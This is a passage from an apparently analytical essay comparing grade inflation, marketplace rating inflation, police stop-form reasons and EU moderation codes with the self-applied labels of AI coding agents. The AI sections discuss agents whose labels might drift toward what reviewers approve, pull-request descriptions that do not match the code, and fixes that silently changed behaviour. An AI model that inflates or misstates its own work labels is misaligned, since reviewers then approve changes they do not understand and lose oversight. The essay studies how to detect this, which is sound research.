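Economists have come closer to holding quality fixed in studies of customer ratings. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) shows that average ratings rose over time in five online marketplaces, two for freelance work and one each for home rentals, short-term rentals of a durable item, and local services. The researchers had detailed records from one of the freelance marketplaces, where employers hire people for remote jobs such as programming and data entry, then rate them from one to five stars.

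Filippas, Horton and Golden's 2020 draft of *Reputation Inflation* reports that the share of completed contracts in that market with a perfect five stars rose from 33% at the start of the data in 2007 to 85% at the end in 2016. The entropy of whether a contract got five stars fell from 0.91 to 0.61 bits. Unlike Harvard's A, the top rating had gone well past a 50% share, where this entropy is highest. Simple retaliation can't explain the rise, because the platform shows each side's feedback only once both have submitted it or the deadline has passed, so a worker can't respond to a harsh rating by giving one.

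Ratings could have risen because employers were happier or because they had lowered their standards. To separate the two, the researchers used the written comments that employers leave with the stars. They trained a model on 1,492 early reviews to predict the stars from the text, then applied it to all later reviews. Its predictions therefore estimate how many stars the later comments would have earned in the early period.

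The average rating rose from 3.96 to 4.86 stars, but the average prediction rose only to 4.25. The share of the rise due to lower standards is therefore

$$\frac{4.86 - 4.25}{4.86 - 3.96} \approx 68\%,$$

and the remaining third or so reflects happier employers. When the researchers trained the model on 10,555 reviews from a later period instead, they put the share at 56.6%.

These percentages differ between versions. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017) attributed at least 35–45% of the rise to lower standards. The 2019 version of *Reputation Inflation* raised this to more than 50%. The published article's abstract gives no percentage and attributes "much of" the rise to inflation. All the versions find substantial inflation, but the share depends on choices in the analysis.

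Filippas and colleagues regard their estimate as a lower bound because written praise can inflate too, as when one employer called a worker's code "the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development". But the method could also overstate inflation, because comments are an imperfect guide to satisfaction and a model trained on noisy text gives predictions that stay too close to the average of its training period. Suppose the text captures 60% of the variation in how satisfied employers are. In a simple linear model, a real improvement of 0.5 stars would then raise the average prediction by only 0.3, and the method would count the other 0.2 as inflation. The predicted rise of 0.29 stars would correspond to a real rise of 0.48, and the share due to lower standards would fall from 68% to 46%.

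A simpler comparison, which needs no model, is between the star ratings that employers gave in 2008 and 2015 alongside identical short sentences. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. The ratings that accompanied common phrases of praise also rose.

### Whether bad sellers left

Ratings would also rise if poorly rated workers left and good ones stayed. This happens to some extent in most markets, and it would be a real improvement in worker quality. The text comparison already accounts for it, because employers who hire better workers should write happier comments, which raises the predicted score along with the actual one. Any increase caused by bad workers leaving is therefore part of the one-third that the researchers attribute to satisfaction.

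They also tested whether ratings rose because weak workers were weeded out. If so, ratings for workers on their first job should have risen little, because nobody had had time to weed them out. But those ratings rose much like everyone else's. So did ratings from first-time employers, ratings between pairs who had never worked together, and ratings for both cheap and expensive jobs. A reputation for strictness might still keep weak workers from joining. That wouldn't show up in these comparisons, but it should show up in the written comments.

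It would be harder to spot a change in which raters stayed. If employers who gave many stars with lukewarm comments stayed while stricter ones left, the gap between stars and text would widen even though no individual had changed how they rated. To check, the researchers measured how generous each employer who gave feedback in early 2009 was with stars, relative to their own comments. The more generous employers were no more likely than the others to remain in later years.

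### Private ratings that became public

The strongest evidence comes from a second rating that the platform added alongside the public stars. The platform asked employers whether they would hire the worker again and promised not to show the answer to workers or other employers. About 15% of employers gave a plainly negative answer, while fewer than 4% gave three stars or fewer in public. In June 2014 the platform replaced the question with a score from 0 to 10 for how likely employers were to recommend the worker.

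| Private answer: would you hire this worker again? | Share of employers | Of these, gave more than 4.75 stars in public |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely yes | 65.7% | 95.7% |
| Probably yes | 19.4% | 71.3% |
| Probably not | 8.3% | 34.3% |
| Definitely not | 6.6% | 15.7% |

Of the employers who would definitely not rehire a worker, 28.4% still gave that worker at least four stars in public. Almost no employers publicly gave a poor rating to a worker they would rehire.

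Yet the public ratings still carried information. About 5% of contracts in the top band had a privately dissatisfied employer, against 57% of those below it. Although four ratings in five were in the top band, knowing only whether a rating was there removes 0.19 of the 0.61 bits of uncertainty about whether the employer was privately dissatisfied, or nearly a third. This figure somewhat overstates how well the ratings indicate quality, because the same person gave both the public rating and the private answer, and an employer with unreasonable expectations would be negative in both.

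It also covers only employers who left both kinds of feedback. In the 2017 version, Filippas and colleagues found that employers with a bad private opinion were much more likely to give no public rating. The public record therefore omits many bad experiences. This is the selective labels problem again, except that here the rater decides which cases get a label.

From June 2014 to early 2015, the average private score fell while the average public rating of the same contracts rose slightly. Their changes relative to their starting levels differed by 3.5 percentage points. Greater employer satisfaction doesn't easily explain this divergence. Unlike the estimate from written comments, this comparison doesn't depend on how accurately a model interprets text.

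In March 2015 the platform announced it would start showing workers' average private scores on their profiles. It updated each average only after five new scores, so that workers couldn't tell who had given which score. Private scores began to rise at once, while the scores a model predicted from the written comments barely moved. Across about 900,000 contracts, the gap between actual and predicted private scores widened by 0.13 points on average, about 8% of its standard deviation. Filippas and colleagues also compared each employer before and after the announcement, and found an immediate rise of 0.07 points and then about 0.01 more each month.

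These are small amounts on a ten-point scale, but they accumulated in little more than a year. In the 2019 version, Filippas and colleagues projected that if the pace continued, the average would reach the maximum about seven years after the change. That projection extends far beyond the data, so the direction is better established than the timetable. However, the platform made the change for everyone at once, so the researchers had no unaffected employers for comparison.

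The averages hid who had given each score, so employers' fear of angering a worker can't easily explain the rise. The researchers conclude that many employers don't want to damage a worker's prospects. They acknowledge that scores could also have risen because workers began telling employers how much the private score now mattered.

### Why a lenient rating spreads

Reluctance to do harm explains why ratings are generous, but not why they keep rising. Filippas and colleagues suggest that each lenient rating makes an honest one more damaging. A three-star rating does little harm when many workers have three stars, but it can keep a worker from getting the next job when almost everyone has five. A considerate employer therefore rounds up, and the average rises again.

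Their basic mathematical model doesn't quite produce this spiral. In it, half of the workers are good and satisfy 80% of their employers, and the other half satisfy 20%. A worker's pay equals the expected chance of satisfying the next employer, given the worker's latest rating. If all employers rate honestly, pay is 0.68 after a good rating and 0.32 after a bad one, so a bad rating costs the worker 0.36. If nearly all employers give good ratings whether or not they were satisfied, a good rating carries almost no information, and pay after one falls to 0.50. Pay after a bad rating is still 0.32, so the cost of a bad rating halves to 0.18, which should make it easier for employers to be honest.

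The researchers get closer to the spiral in an extension where some work is disastrous and employers always report disasters honestly. As employers become more lenient about ordinary disappointments, a larger share of the remaining bad ratings comes from disasters, so a bad rating makes a worker look worse than before. Lenient rating therefore reinforces itself only if bad ratings remain believable, which seems plausible in a market where they are rare but still occur.

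### How much the inflated ratings still reveal

For each quarter from 2007 to 2016, Filippas and colleagues measured how much of the variation in ratings depended on the worker being rated. The share that did not depend on the worker, which they treat as noise, grew from 0.32 to 0.70. They take this as evidence that ratings became less informative about workers' quality.

That reading depends on workers' abilities having stayed equally spread out. If the weakest left and the rest became more alike, the share would grow even if employers rated as carefully as ever. Having few ratings per worker also distorts the measurement. With only two each, the worker's identity appears to explain about half of the variation even if the ratings are random, for the same reason that small audits overstate mutual information. An increase in jobs per worker would therefore raise the measured noise by itself.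 This is less of a worry because the researchers got similar results when they required a different minimum number of jobs per worker.

A buyer who can look at many ratings loses less than these figures suggest. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) combined eBay records with a survey and a model of when buyers leave ratings. They estimate that after 25 transactions, a buyer can identify a seller's type with more than 95% likelihood, even though the ratings are biased.

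In the model with two kinds of worker, lenient raters slow this down. Suppose an employer has no idea which kind a worker is and wants to be right 95% of the time. If every rating is honest, seven are enough. If half of the dissatisfied employers give a good rating anyway, the employer needs 20, and if nine in ten do, about 130. When raters are this lenient, three perfect ratings don't distinguish a new worker from any other. The occasional bad rating is still informative, but the employer needs a much longer record and has to know how lenient the raters are.

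### How far the comparison with an AI proposer goes

In all three cases the label affects someone's prospects, but the person or system that chooses it stands in a different place.

| | Grades | Marketplace ratings | An agent's justification labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the label | The professor | The customer | The agent |
| Whose work it describes | The student's | The seller's | The agent's own |
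| Who gains from a favourable one | The student, and the professor if it attracts enrolment | The seller, while the customer avoids guilt or complaints | The agent, if approval shapes its training |
| What the reader decides | Honours, admissions and jobs | Whom to hire or buy from next | Whether to approve this one change |

Customers judge someone else's work and usually gain nothing directly from praising it, so they inflate ratings out of sympathy, embarrassment or fear of a complaint. An agent describes its own proposals, and unequal approval rates and repeated retraining are enough to shift its labels even without such feelings. Its labels might therefore inflate faster than customers' ratings, but only while it is being retrained or can remember past decisions. Otherwise it can't drift in response to approvals, whereas the pressure on people is constant. How fast an agent's labels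 inflate depends on its training schedule, which can't be learned from the history of grades.

Professors also respond to rewards that may hardly exist. Many believe that strict grading and heavy workloads will hurt their course evaluations, yet Claybaugh cites an internal analysis in which grades only weakly predicted evaluation scores and workload did not predict them. An agent that learns from approvals responds to the actual approval rates, including differences the engineer has never noticed, so the log is better evidence of its incentive than a survey of the engineers would be.

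A customer hiring a freelancer can't inspect work that doesn't exist yet, but an engineer reviewing an agent's change can read the code and check whether a "security fix" fixes anything. Inflated grades and ratings can mislead readers who have nothing else to go on. An engineer who reads the code depends less on the label, so an inflated label does most of its harm when the engineer is too busy to read the change.

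Private ratings suggest a similar test for an AI agent. A company could ask the agent for a second label that no engineer sees and that isn't used in approval or training, then compare it with the label the agent gives for review. If the private label stayed close to what audits found while the public one drifted, that would suggest that the approval process caused the drift. Agreement between the two labels would be harder to interpret. Employers changed their answers when they knew who would read them, but an agent may have learned to write "security fix" out of habit and do so in both labels.

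A long record is less useful for judging an agent than for judging a seller. The 25 transactions on eBay are informative because a seller changes little between sales, so old ratings are relevant to the next purchase. Each code change is new and comes with only one label. An engineer can still audit 25 past changes labeled "security fix" to find out how reliably the agent uses that label, but the result holds only while the agent stays the same, and retraining on approvals may change how it uses the label.

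## Observation of official reason codes: police stops and content moderation

Police officers and social media companies sometimes have to file coded reasons for their own actions. This is closer to what the maintenance agent does when it labels a change than professors and customers judging other people's work. Large records of such codes exist for pedestrian stops in New York City and for decisions by online platforms in the European Union (EU) to restrict what users post. In both cases, the officer or company files the code after acting, so the code can't help them get permission, but it can help them defend the action in a later review.

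### The New York stop form

*Terry v. Ohio*, a 1968 Supreme Court decision, allows American police to briefly stop someone on reasonable suspicion of a crime if they can state specific facts behind the suspicion. New York officers used to explain each stop in their own words. In 2003 the city settled a lawsuit by agreeing to use a tick-box form. The city and the plaintiffs together chose the reasons listed on the form, drawing on categories that should satisfy a court. In *Following the Script*, Fagan and Geller (2015) analysed more than 4.5 million stops recorded on these forms from 2004 to 2012.

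Officers could tick any number of the form's 20 boxes. In about 95% of stops they ticked between one and six, which allows 60,459 possible combinations, so the form left plenty of room to describe individual cases. Fagan and Geller grouped the boxes into nine broader reasons and followed their use over time.

| What officers recorded | 2004 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of reasons per stop | 3.0 | 3.8 (2012) |
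| Stops with five or more reasons | 16.5% | 29.5% (2012) |
| Evasive or furtive behaviour | about 40% | over 60% (2011) |
| "Other", with details written by hand | nearly 30% | just under 20% (2011) |

The "evasive or furtive" group covers furtive movements, evasive answers and changing direction at the sight of an officer. Fagan and Geller point out that almost any movement could count as furtive, including a glance at the police. Over time, officers checked fewer of the "other" boxes, which required them to write down what they had seen.

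During these years supervisors pressed officers to make more stops. The annual total passed 685,000 in 2011, although serious crime was falling. Fagan and Geller suspect that officers developed scripts, stock accounts that spread among colleagues and contain just enough to satisfy a reviewer. They inferred this from the pattern in the forms and didn't observe officers learning or sharing scripts.

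There are more innocent explanations. Better training could have taught officers to record more of what they noticed. Fagan and Geller consider this but think it less likely, because officers increasingly relied on a few broad reasons. They also acknowledge that officers may have avoided "other" because it took longer to fill in. The stops may also have changed. If officers made more stops on their own initiative and fewer after a witness's report, suspicious behaviour would become a more common reason.

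The label counts can't settle this. A box that officers tick in 40% of stops has the same entropy, 0.97 bits, as one they tick in 60%, just as with Harvard's A grades. The average number of reasons per stop is more revealing on a form like this, where an extra tick takes no effort and is unlikely to weaken the officer's case. Officers can then add reasons without dropping any. If the maintenance agent could attach several labels to one change, it might add "security fix" to every change and keep its other labels accurate. An analyst would have to count the labels per change to notice.

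### A reason that researchers could check

One box on the form says that the area has a high incidence of the type of offence under investigation. Unlike a claim that a man moved furtively in 2009, this can still be checked, because the police department has separate records of reported crime. Fagan and Geller divided the city's precincts into fifths by crime rate and found that officers were almost equally likely to tick "high crime area" in the safest fifth and in the most dangerous fifth. The results were similar for smaller areas, so a few dangerous streets inside safe precincts don't explain them.

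This comparison is decisive because the forms alone look reasonable. Officers ticked the box in 56% of stops, and most stops took place in high-crime neighbourhoods, so the box could have been accurate. But if officers tick it at the same rate in every fifth of precincts, a tick gives no information about how dangerous the precinct is. Crime records serve here as the reference labeller did for the agent's changes.

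Officers may still have had something narrower in mind than a precinct's overall crime rate, such as recent burglaries on one block. Grunwald and Fagan (2019), in *The End of Intuition-Based High-Crime Areas*, tested many such possibilities on 2,455,030 stops from 2007 to 2012. They excluded stops in which officers were answering a radio call about a particular suspect. Their tests covered different types of crime, periods from one month to two years, and areas of two sizes: whole precincts, which average four square miles, and census areas of about a twentieth of a square mile.

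Crime rates explained only about 1% of the variation in whether officers ticked the high-crime-area box. In separate analyses of each type of suspected crime, the figure was at most about 2%. In the most detailed model of all stops, higher values on 12 of the 20 crime measures went with fewer ticks, once the model accounted for the other measures. In 98% of the small areas, officers ticked the box in at least 30% of stops.

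The identity of the officer mattered far more. Among officers who had made at least 50 stops, 21% ticked the box less than a quarter of the time and 40% ticked it more than three quarters of the time. A model with details of the crime, the suspect and the neighbourhood explained about 2% of the variation, and adding the officer's identity raised this to 40%. The gaps between officers didn't shrink when the researchers compared stops in the same area, so differences in where officers worked don't explain them. The box was therefore informative about an officer's habits, but hardly at all about the place. Varied labels in a log that combines several AI agents could likewise reflect mainly which agent proposed each change, which the engineer may already know.

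Comparing stops by the same officer, Grunwald and Fagan also found that officers were about 2 percentage points more likely to tick the box for a Black suspect than for a white one. That is about the same as the difference between the safest and the most violent small area in the city. The difference between an area with no Black residents and one with only Black residents was about 4.5 points.

Officers could have filled in the forms this way without lying. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that presence in a high-crime area could contribute to reasonable suspicion, but it didn't define "high-crime area". Officers might not know the crime figures, or might disagree about how much crime counts as high. They also completed the form after the stop, so Grunwald and Fagan consider it a better guide to how an officer would defend the stop in court than to what the officer was thinking beforehand.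 Their study covers one police department, and Fagan had been an expert witness for the people who sued that department over the stops.

### Whether the reasons predicted anything

Fagan and Geller also tested whether officers' reasons helped explain the pattern of stops. They first predicted the number of stops in each precinct and quarter from local conditions such as crime, population, poverty and the number of officers on patrol. They then added the share of stops for which officers gave each reason. They argued that if the reasons described real suspicious behaviour, the second set of predictions should be noticeably better.

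In five of seven models, the reasons raised the share of explained variation by at most 10 percentage points. The exceptions were the models for drug stops, where the share rose from 29% to 52%, and trespass stops, where it rose from 30% to 57%. But the reason that best predicted drug stops was "drug transaction", which nearly repeats the suspected crime. Trespass stops were concentrated in public housing, which the police treated as a high-crime area as a matter of policy.

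This test is less convincing than the comparison with crime records, because every officer could give accurate reasons even if the mix of reasons didn't predict how many stops a precinct makes. The models also use precinct totals, so they can't show whether a reason fitted the person stopped.

Grunwald and Fagan found that officers made an arrest in 6.6% of stops, and that an arrest was 1.8 percentage points less likely when the officer had ticked "high crime area". Accounting for the other ticked reasons reduced the difference to 0.7 points. Officers who had ticked the box were also less likely to find a weapon, and about equally likely to find other contraband. The researchers suggest that officers may have used the box to help justify their weakest stops.

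With more than 1.6 million stops, the 1.8-point difference is statistically clear, but knowing whether the box was checked removes only about 0.001 bits of the 0.35 bits of uncertainty about whether a stop will end in an arrest. The arrest figures also have the selective labels problem, because they cover only people whom officers chose to stop. If officers correctly need less additional evidence to stop someone in a high-crime area, arrests may be no more common there, and the box will look useless. The comparison with crime rates avoids this problem, because a block's crime rate doesn't depend on whom an officer stops there.

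### Coded reasons for removing posts

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users a statement of reasons when removing or restricting their content. Platforms must also send each statement to a public database, after removing personal data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. No official approves or rejects individual decisions, although the Commission can take action against platforms that break the rules.

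Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, examined all 353.12 million statements that eight large social media platforms filed in the database's first 100 days, from September 2023 to January 2024. In each statement, the platform had to give a legal ground, either that the content was illegal or that it broke the platform's own terms, and choose one of 14 categories. It could also add more specific keywords from a list of 55.

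| Platform | Statements (millions) | Usual legal ground | Commonest category | Statements with a keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 184.8 | Broke terms | Scope of platform service | None |
| Facebook | 79.1 | Broke terms | Scope of platform service | None |
| Pinterest | 60.3 | Broke terms | Pornography or sexualised content | 88% |
| YouTube | 19.3 | Broke terms | Scope of platform service | 83%, all "other" |
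| Instagram | 8.1 | Broke terms | Scope of platform service | None |
| Snapchat | 1.1 | Broke terms | No single dominant category | 11% |
| X | 0.5 | Illegal | Pornography or sexualised content | 100%, nearly half "other" |
| LinkedIn | 0.04 | Broke terms | Scope of platform service | None |

Almost every platform gave the same legal ground in more than 99% of its statements. At 99%, the entropy is 0.08 bits. X gave the opposite ground, "illegal", every time, so its entropy was zero. Across all the platforms together, "illegal" mostly identifies a statement as coming from X. The database already names the platform, so the legal ground adds almost no information.

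The codes may still be accurate, since content can be illegal and also break a platform's terms. The form had an optional field for marking that both applied, but only Snapchat used it, in 12.2% of its statements.

X's codes are harder to believe. In a separate public report covering 54 days, X said it had taken 2.05 million actions on accounts and posts, and had automated 74.3% of the account actions and 36.5% of the post actions. Yet it filed only 466,400 statements in the database over 100 days, and marked all of them as involving no automation. Spam and platform manipulation accounted for 95% of the account actions in the report, but X filed 99.8% of its database statements under "synthetic media", a code for material such as AI-generated images.

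Other platforms' accounts of their own automation also disagreed with the database. TikTok reported automatic removal for 45% of non-advertising content, but the corresponding figure in the database was 95%. Facebook and Instagram reported that they automatically removed more than 90% of the posts they took down, but neither filed any fully automated decisions. They marked nearly all their decisions as partly automated, which Trujillo and colleagues think may be because they understand the term differently.

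Comparing two reports from the same company can reveal a contradiction, but it can't establish which report is right. To check a category, a researcher would need to see the post. The database doesn't contain the posts, so it has no equivalent of New York's crime records. Researchers can show that a code hardly varies, but not how often it describes the content correctly.

### A list that fitted badly

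Part of the problem was that codes on the list overlapped. "Scope of platform service" covered nudity, age limits, language and geographical requirements, and goods that a platform doesn't allow. A platform that removed a nude photo could use that code or "pornography or sexualised content". Two platforms might therefore remove the same photo for the same reason but give different codes, or use the same code for unrelated material. Trujillo and colleagues conclude that differences between platforms' codes can't be taken as differences in what they removed.

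The keywords could have made this clearer, but half of the platforms never used them. YouTube added a keyword to about 83% of its statements, but it was always "other". YouTube said it had not finished mapping its own rules to the database's list. This suggests how automation can make a code uninformative. A company that handles millions of decisions is unlikely to choose a code separately for each one. If it uses a table to translate its internal rules into official codes, one vague entry affects every statement based on that rule.

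The list also had no option for restrictions on a whole account. Facebook and Instagram gave the content type as "other" in more than half of their statements, with a note that the target was an account. Trujillo and colleagues blame both the list and the platforms. The platforms had only a few months to adapt after a public consultation in mid-2023, but they also omitted details they could probably have supplied. For example, none of the eight specified the language of the content, although most if not all can detect it. Trujillo and colleagues presume that the platforms left the field blank because it was optional.

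Much of the missing information therefore probably existed inside the companies. X's own report used 14 categories of violation and distinguished violent speech from abuse and spam, but its database codes hid most of these distinctions. Companies may have used vague codes to protect themselves, since a vague code may give a regulator less to object to. But a poor list of codes and an unfinished translation of company categories into that list could produce the same result without that motive.

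Platforms kept up this habit after the first 100 days. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) analysed 439 million statements from eight very large platforms. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) cites it, along with other studies, as evidence that platforms often choose broad categories and don't say exactly which of their terms a post violated.

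### What the 2025 categories changed

The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect* (2025) announced new rules that took effect on 1 July 2025. The rules gave platforms a common template for their periodic public reports, and the Commission revised the database to match. The current list, in the Commission's *API and Schema*, has 16 categories, including separate ones for self-harm and cyber violence. It no longer includes "scope of platform service" or "pornography or sexualised content".

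The new list still has a catch-all, "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Nudity and age restrictions are available as keywords, but keywords are still optional. Trujillo and colleagues had recommended making them compulsory. A platform can therefore file a removed nude photo as an "other violation" without adding a keyword. The list of content types still has no entry for accounts.

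Researchers can compare sources more easily, which is the main improvement. The database and the periodic reports now use the same categories and keywords, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity*. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci compared the two for the second half of 2025, when the same eight platforms filed 630.27 million statements. They found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness on every platform, and many of the earlier problems remained.

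Delays were among these problems. X filed almost nothing for the first 56 days, and its median delay over the six months was 30.9 days. An analyst who counted codes by filing date would see X's reasons disappear and then return in large numbers, even if its moderation had been steady. The new categories also mean that codes from before and after July 2025 can't be compared unless someone applies both lists to the same decisions.

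### Lost information or a poor list

The boxes on the New York form stayed the same, so a new list can't explain the rise in officers' use of "evasive or furtive". But that rise doesn't prove that the reason became less informative, because nobody has an independent record of the behaviour. Researchers could compare the "high crime area" box with crime rates, but they combined several years of stops. Officers cited location in about three quarters of stops throughout the period, and the box may have carried almost no information even in 2004. To show a loss, researchers would have to repeat the comparison year by year and find that the relationship had weakened.

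The platforms' codes were uninformative from the start. The legal ground was almost constant in the database's first 100 days, and YouTube's keywords were all "other". Gradual drift towards codes that reviewers prefer therefore can't explain the pattern.

The two problems can look identical in a later audit of the maintenance agent. Suppose that after a year, changes labelled "cleanup" are as likely to be good as those labelled "bug fix". The agent may have learned which label gets approved, or the list may never have had a suitable label for much of its work. For instance, if updates to outside software libraries have no label, the agent might always have filed them under "cleanup", whatever their quality. An audit from the agent's first weeks, before it has retrained on any approvals, would help distinguish these explanations. If the labels were informative then, the company should look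 for what changed; otherwise, it should start by checking the list and its definitions.

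## Observation of AI systems at work: coding agents and permission requests

On GitHub, anyone can see which changes AI systems propose and which ones people accept. A coding agent submits its work as a pull request, which contains the changed code, a title and a written description. The maintainers, who run the project, then merge the request or close it without merging. Unlike the New York stop form, the description reaches the reviewer before the decision, so it can affect the outcome. The public dataset AIDev collects these requests. Its October 2025 version contains 71,677 requests from six agents, all in projects that more than 100 GitHub users have starred.

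These records are incomplete as approval logs because they rarely show whether a change was good, and the agent usually doesn't pick a reason from a fixed list. Researchers, or a language model they use, later sort the requests into types such as "bug fix".

Sorting a code change under a single label is often awkward. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, studied 567 pull requests written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of requests that the same developers had written without it. The researchers classified 213 of the merged agent requests by hand and found that 39.9% had more than one purpose, compared with 12.2% of the human ones. The most common combination was a new feature with tests. If an agent had to choose one label for such a change, it could pick whichever true label is approved more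 often. It would then use those labels more often, even though every label it gave was true.

### Whether descriptions match the code

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, checked 23,247 closed requests from five agents. They gave each one a similarity score with three parts: whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed ($s_s$), whether the kinds of file it mentions really changed ($s_f$), and whether its wording suits the task type recorded in the dataset ($s_t$). The total is

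$$s = 0.3\,s_s + 0.4\,s_f + 0.3\,s_t,$$

and a request counts as badly mismatched if it scores below 0.61.

Suppose a description promises new tests but the request changes no test file, so $s_f$ is zero. Even if the other two parts are perfect, the total is 0.6 and the request counts as mismatched. If the wording is completely wrong for the task type but everything else is perfect, the total is 0.7 and the request passes. The score is therefore better at detecting missing work than a wrong category.

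By this measure, 406 requests (1.7%) were badly mismatched, but the true figure is probably higher. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of 600 requests by hand. In that sample, the score identified only 54.8% of the mismatches, and 74.2% of the requests it flagged were actual mismatches. Applying both rates to the full set gives about 550 mismatches, or 2.4%. This estimate is rough because the 600 requests were chosen to cover the whole range of scores, not to represent typical requests. The researchers also counted partly accurate descriptions as matching.

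Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, reached a similar result with a different method. They measured how close each description was in meaning to the commit messages, the short notes that accompany each step of a change. On a scale where 1 is identical, agents typically scored 0.86 and people 0.88. An agent may well have written both texts, so this measures consistency more than accuracy. To check the messages against the code itself, they had a separate model write a message from the code alone, then compared it with the original. Agents scored 0.72 and people 0.68.

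Most agents' descriptions therefore still fit the code, at least on the surface. This is good evidence against the crudest failure, in which an agent writes the same description for every change, but it is little help in judging whether the changes were worth making.

Maintainers approved 28.3% of the badly mismatched requests and 80.0% of the others. The figures for each agent make it less clear that this gap comes from reviewers noticing false descriptions and rejecting them.

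| Agent | Badly mismatched requests | Approved, if mismatched | Approved, if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 234 | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| OpenAI Codex | 128 | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Cursor | 31 | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Devin | 11 | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| Claude Code | 2 | 50.0% | 69.3% |

Copilot accounts for more than half of the mismatches, and maintainers approved only eight of its 234. Without Copilot, the approval rates are about 62% and 83%, so the gap shrinks from 52 percentage points to about 20.

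Many of Copilot's mismatches may be unfinished work. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a pull request isn't empty and to look for stock phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". If an agent opens a request with a plan and then stops, the description covers changes that don't exist, and a maintainer will close the request whether or not anyone was misled. The mismatched requests also drew fewer comments than the others, 0.37 against 0.64 on average, which fits abandoned work better than reviewers catching false claims. The link between mismatch and rejection held after controlling for agent, task type and size of change, but those controls don't separate placeholders from finished work.

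Mismatches are also too rare to explain much about which requests maintainers approve. Knowing whether a request is badly mismatched removes about 0.015 of the 0.74 bits of uncertainty about its approval.

### What approval depends on

Even if descriptions mostly fit the code, a reviewer could still base the decision on something else. Qi and colleagues, who re-ran some of the agents' performance fixes, also asked what distinguishes the fixes that maintainers accept. They examined 1,262 agent-written fixes described as making software faster or less wasteful. Maintainers merged 57% of the 1,105 that had been decided.

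The project's history with agents was the best guide to whether maintainers would accept a performance fix. They accepted 33% of these fixes in projects that had previously merged at most 40% of agents' requests, and 84% in projects that had merged more than 90%. Acceptance was also higher for agents with a record in the project, at 37% for agents new to the project and 70% for those with at least 20 requests already merged there.

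The evidence that came with a fix made almost no difference to whether it was merged. About 15% of merged fixes and 20% of rejected ones reported a measurement, and the two groups were about equally likely to include a change to the tests. Knowing whether a fix came with a measurement removes about 0.003 bits of uncertainty about the decision, compared with about 0.09 bits from sorting projects into three bands by their past merge rate.

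A maintainer who has merged 20 sound requests from one agent has some reason to trust the next. But in many projects the reviewer isn't independent, because requests from Codex, Cursor and Claude Code appear under the account of the person operating the agent, and that person usually merges them too. Qi and colleagues found 306 of these self-merged fixes. The operators merged 209 of them within an hour, almost all without a written comment from anyone. One operator merged a fix four minutes after opening it, although the code never set the value that was supposed to prevent the repeated calculation.

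Rejections are hard to interpret as well. Nobody gave a reason for 61% of them, and reviewers asked for a measurement in only 3%. Devin closed 37 of its own requests with a standard message about inactivity, so the log records them as rejections although perhaps nobody made a decision.

One case from the crewAI project comes close to a controlled comparison. Devin proposed deleting two lines that it said duplicated other text. An automated review appeared under a maintainer's account, but nobody approved the request, and Devin closed it eight days later. Four weeks after that, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines, and another contributor approved the request within seven minutes. Because the change was identical, its merit can't explain the different outcomes, unless the project's needs changed in the meantime.

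The content of a fix mattered in one respect. Merged fixes tended to replace existing code, while rejected ones more often added new mechanisms. This difference held within individual agents and projects. Qi and colleagues also gave a language model 40 pairs of fixes, each with one merged and one rejected fix from the same agent and project, and asked which it would merge. It chose the merged fix in 33 pairs. It also judged that the descriptions of 14 rejected fixes overclaimed, compared with seven for merged fixes.

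That suggests maintainers may respond to qualities the researchers' categories missed, including exaggeration. However, the model might have seen these public requests in training, and some of the merged fixes may have improved during review. The safer conclusion is that approval varied with the project's history, not with the features the researchers coded.

### What the performance fixes delivered

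Running a fix is the closest these studies come to checking whether it is good. In the re-runs described earlier, 18 of 30 merged fixes and six of 23 rejected ones passed. The two tests differed at almost every step, so this gap is only weak evidence that maintainers can tell good fixes from bad.

| | Rejected fixes | Merged fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Random, within each programming language, from fixes that reported a measurement | By hand, from fixes that changed a test and were practical to run in isolation |
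| Runs of each version | Three | Twelve at each of three workload sizes |
| Workload | Built by an AI agent for 16 of the 23 | Chosen to include the size of the fix's own test and much larger ones |
| Standard for a claim with a number | At least half of the claimed improvement | At least 5% faster, with a margin of error that reaches the claimed number |
| Standard for a claim without a number | At least 1.2 times as fast | At least 5% faster |
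| Met the standard | 6 of 23 | 18 of 30 |

Suppose a fix claims to double a program's speed but makes it only 1.6 times as fast. It would pass in the rejected group because it achieves more than half of the claimed improvement. It would fail in the merged group unless the margin of error around 1.6 extended to 2. A fix that claims no number and makes the program 10% faster would fail in the rejected group and pass in the merged one.

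The comparison is still unreliable when limited to fixes that claimed a specific number. Four of the ten merged fixes reached their number, as did two of the 16 rejected ones. With counts this small, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the two groups were still chosen differently. To find out whether maintainers recognise good fixes, researchers would need to draw both groups at random from the same set and test them by the same rules.

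The tests of merged fixes also found a problem that Gong and colleagues' score couldn't detect. Fourteen of the 30 fixes changed what the program did in a way their descriptions didn't mention. One was supposed to speed up a rate limiter, which blocks users who make too many requests. After the change, the limiter could let a blocked user through once more than 1,024 users were active. A label such as "performance" would be accurate for that fix, and its description could mention all the right files, but a reviewer could read both without learning about the most important consequence.

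The tests included with the fixes offered little protection against faulty fixes. Qi and colleagues were able to run these tests on the old code in 28 cases, and in 17 of them the tests passed without the fix. A test that passes with or without the fix can't show that the fix works, even though "includes tests" looks reassuring in a log.

### Changes presented as security work

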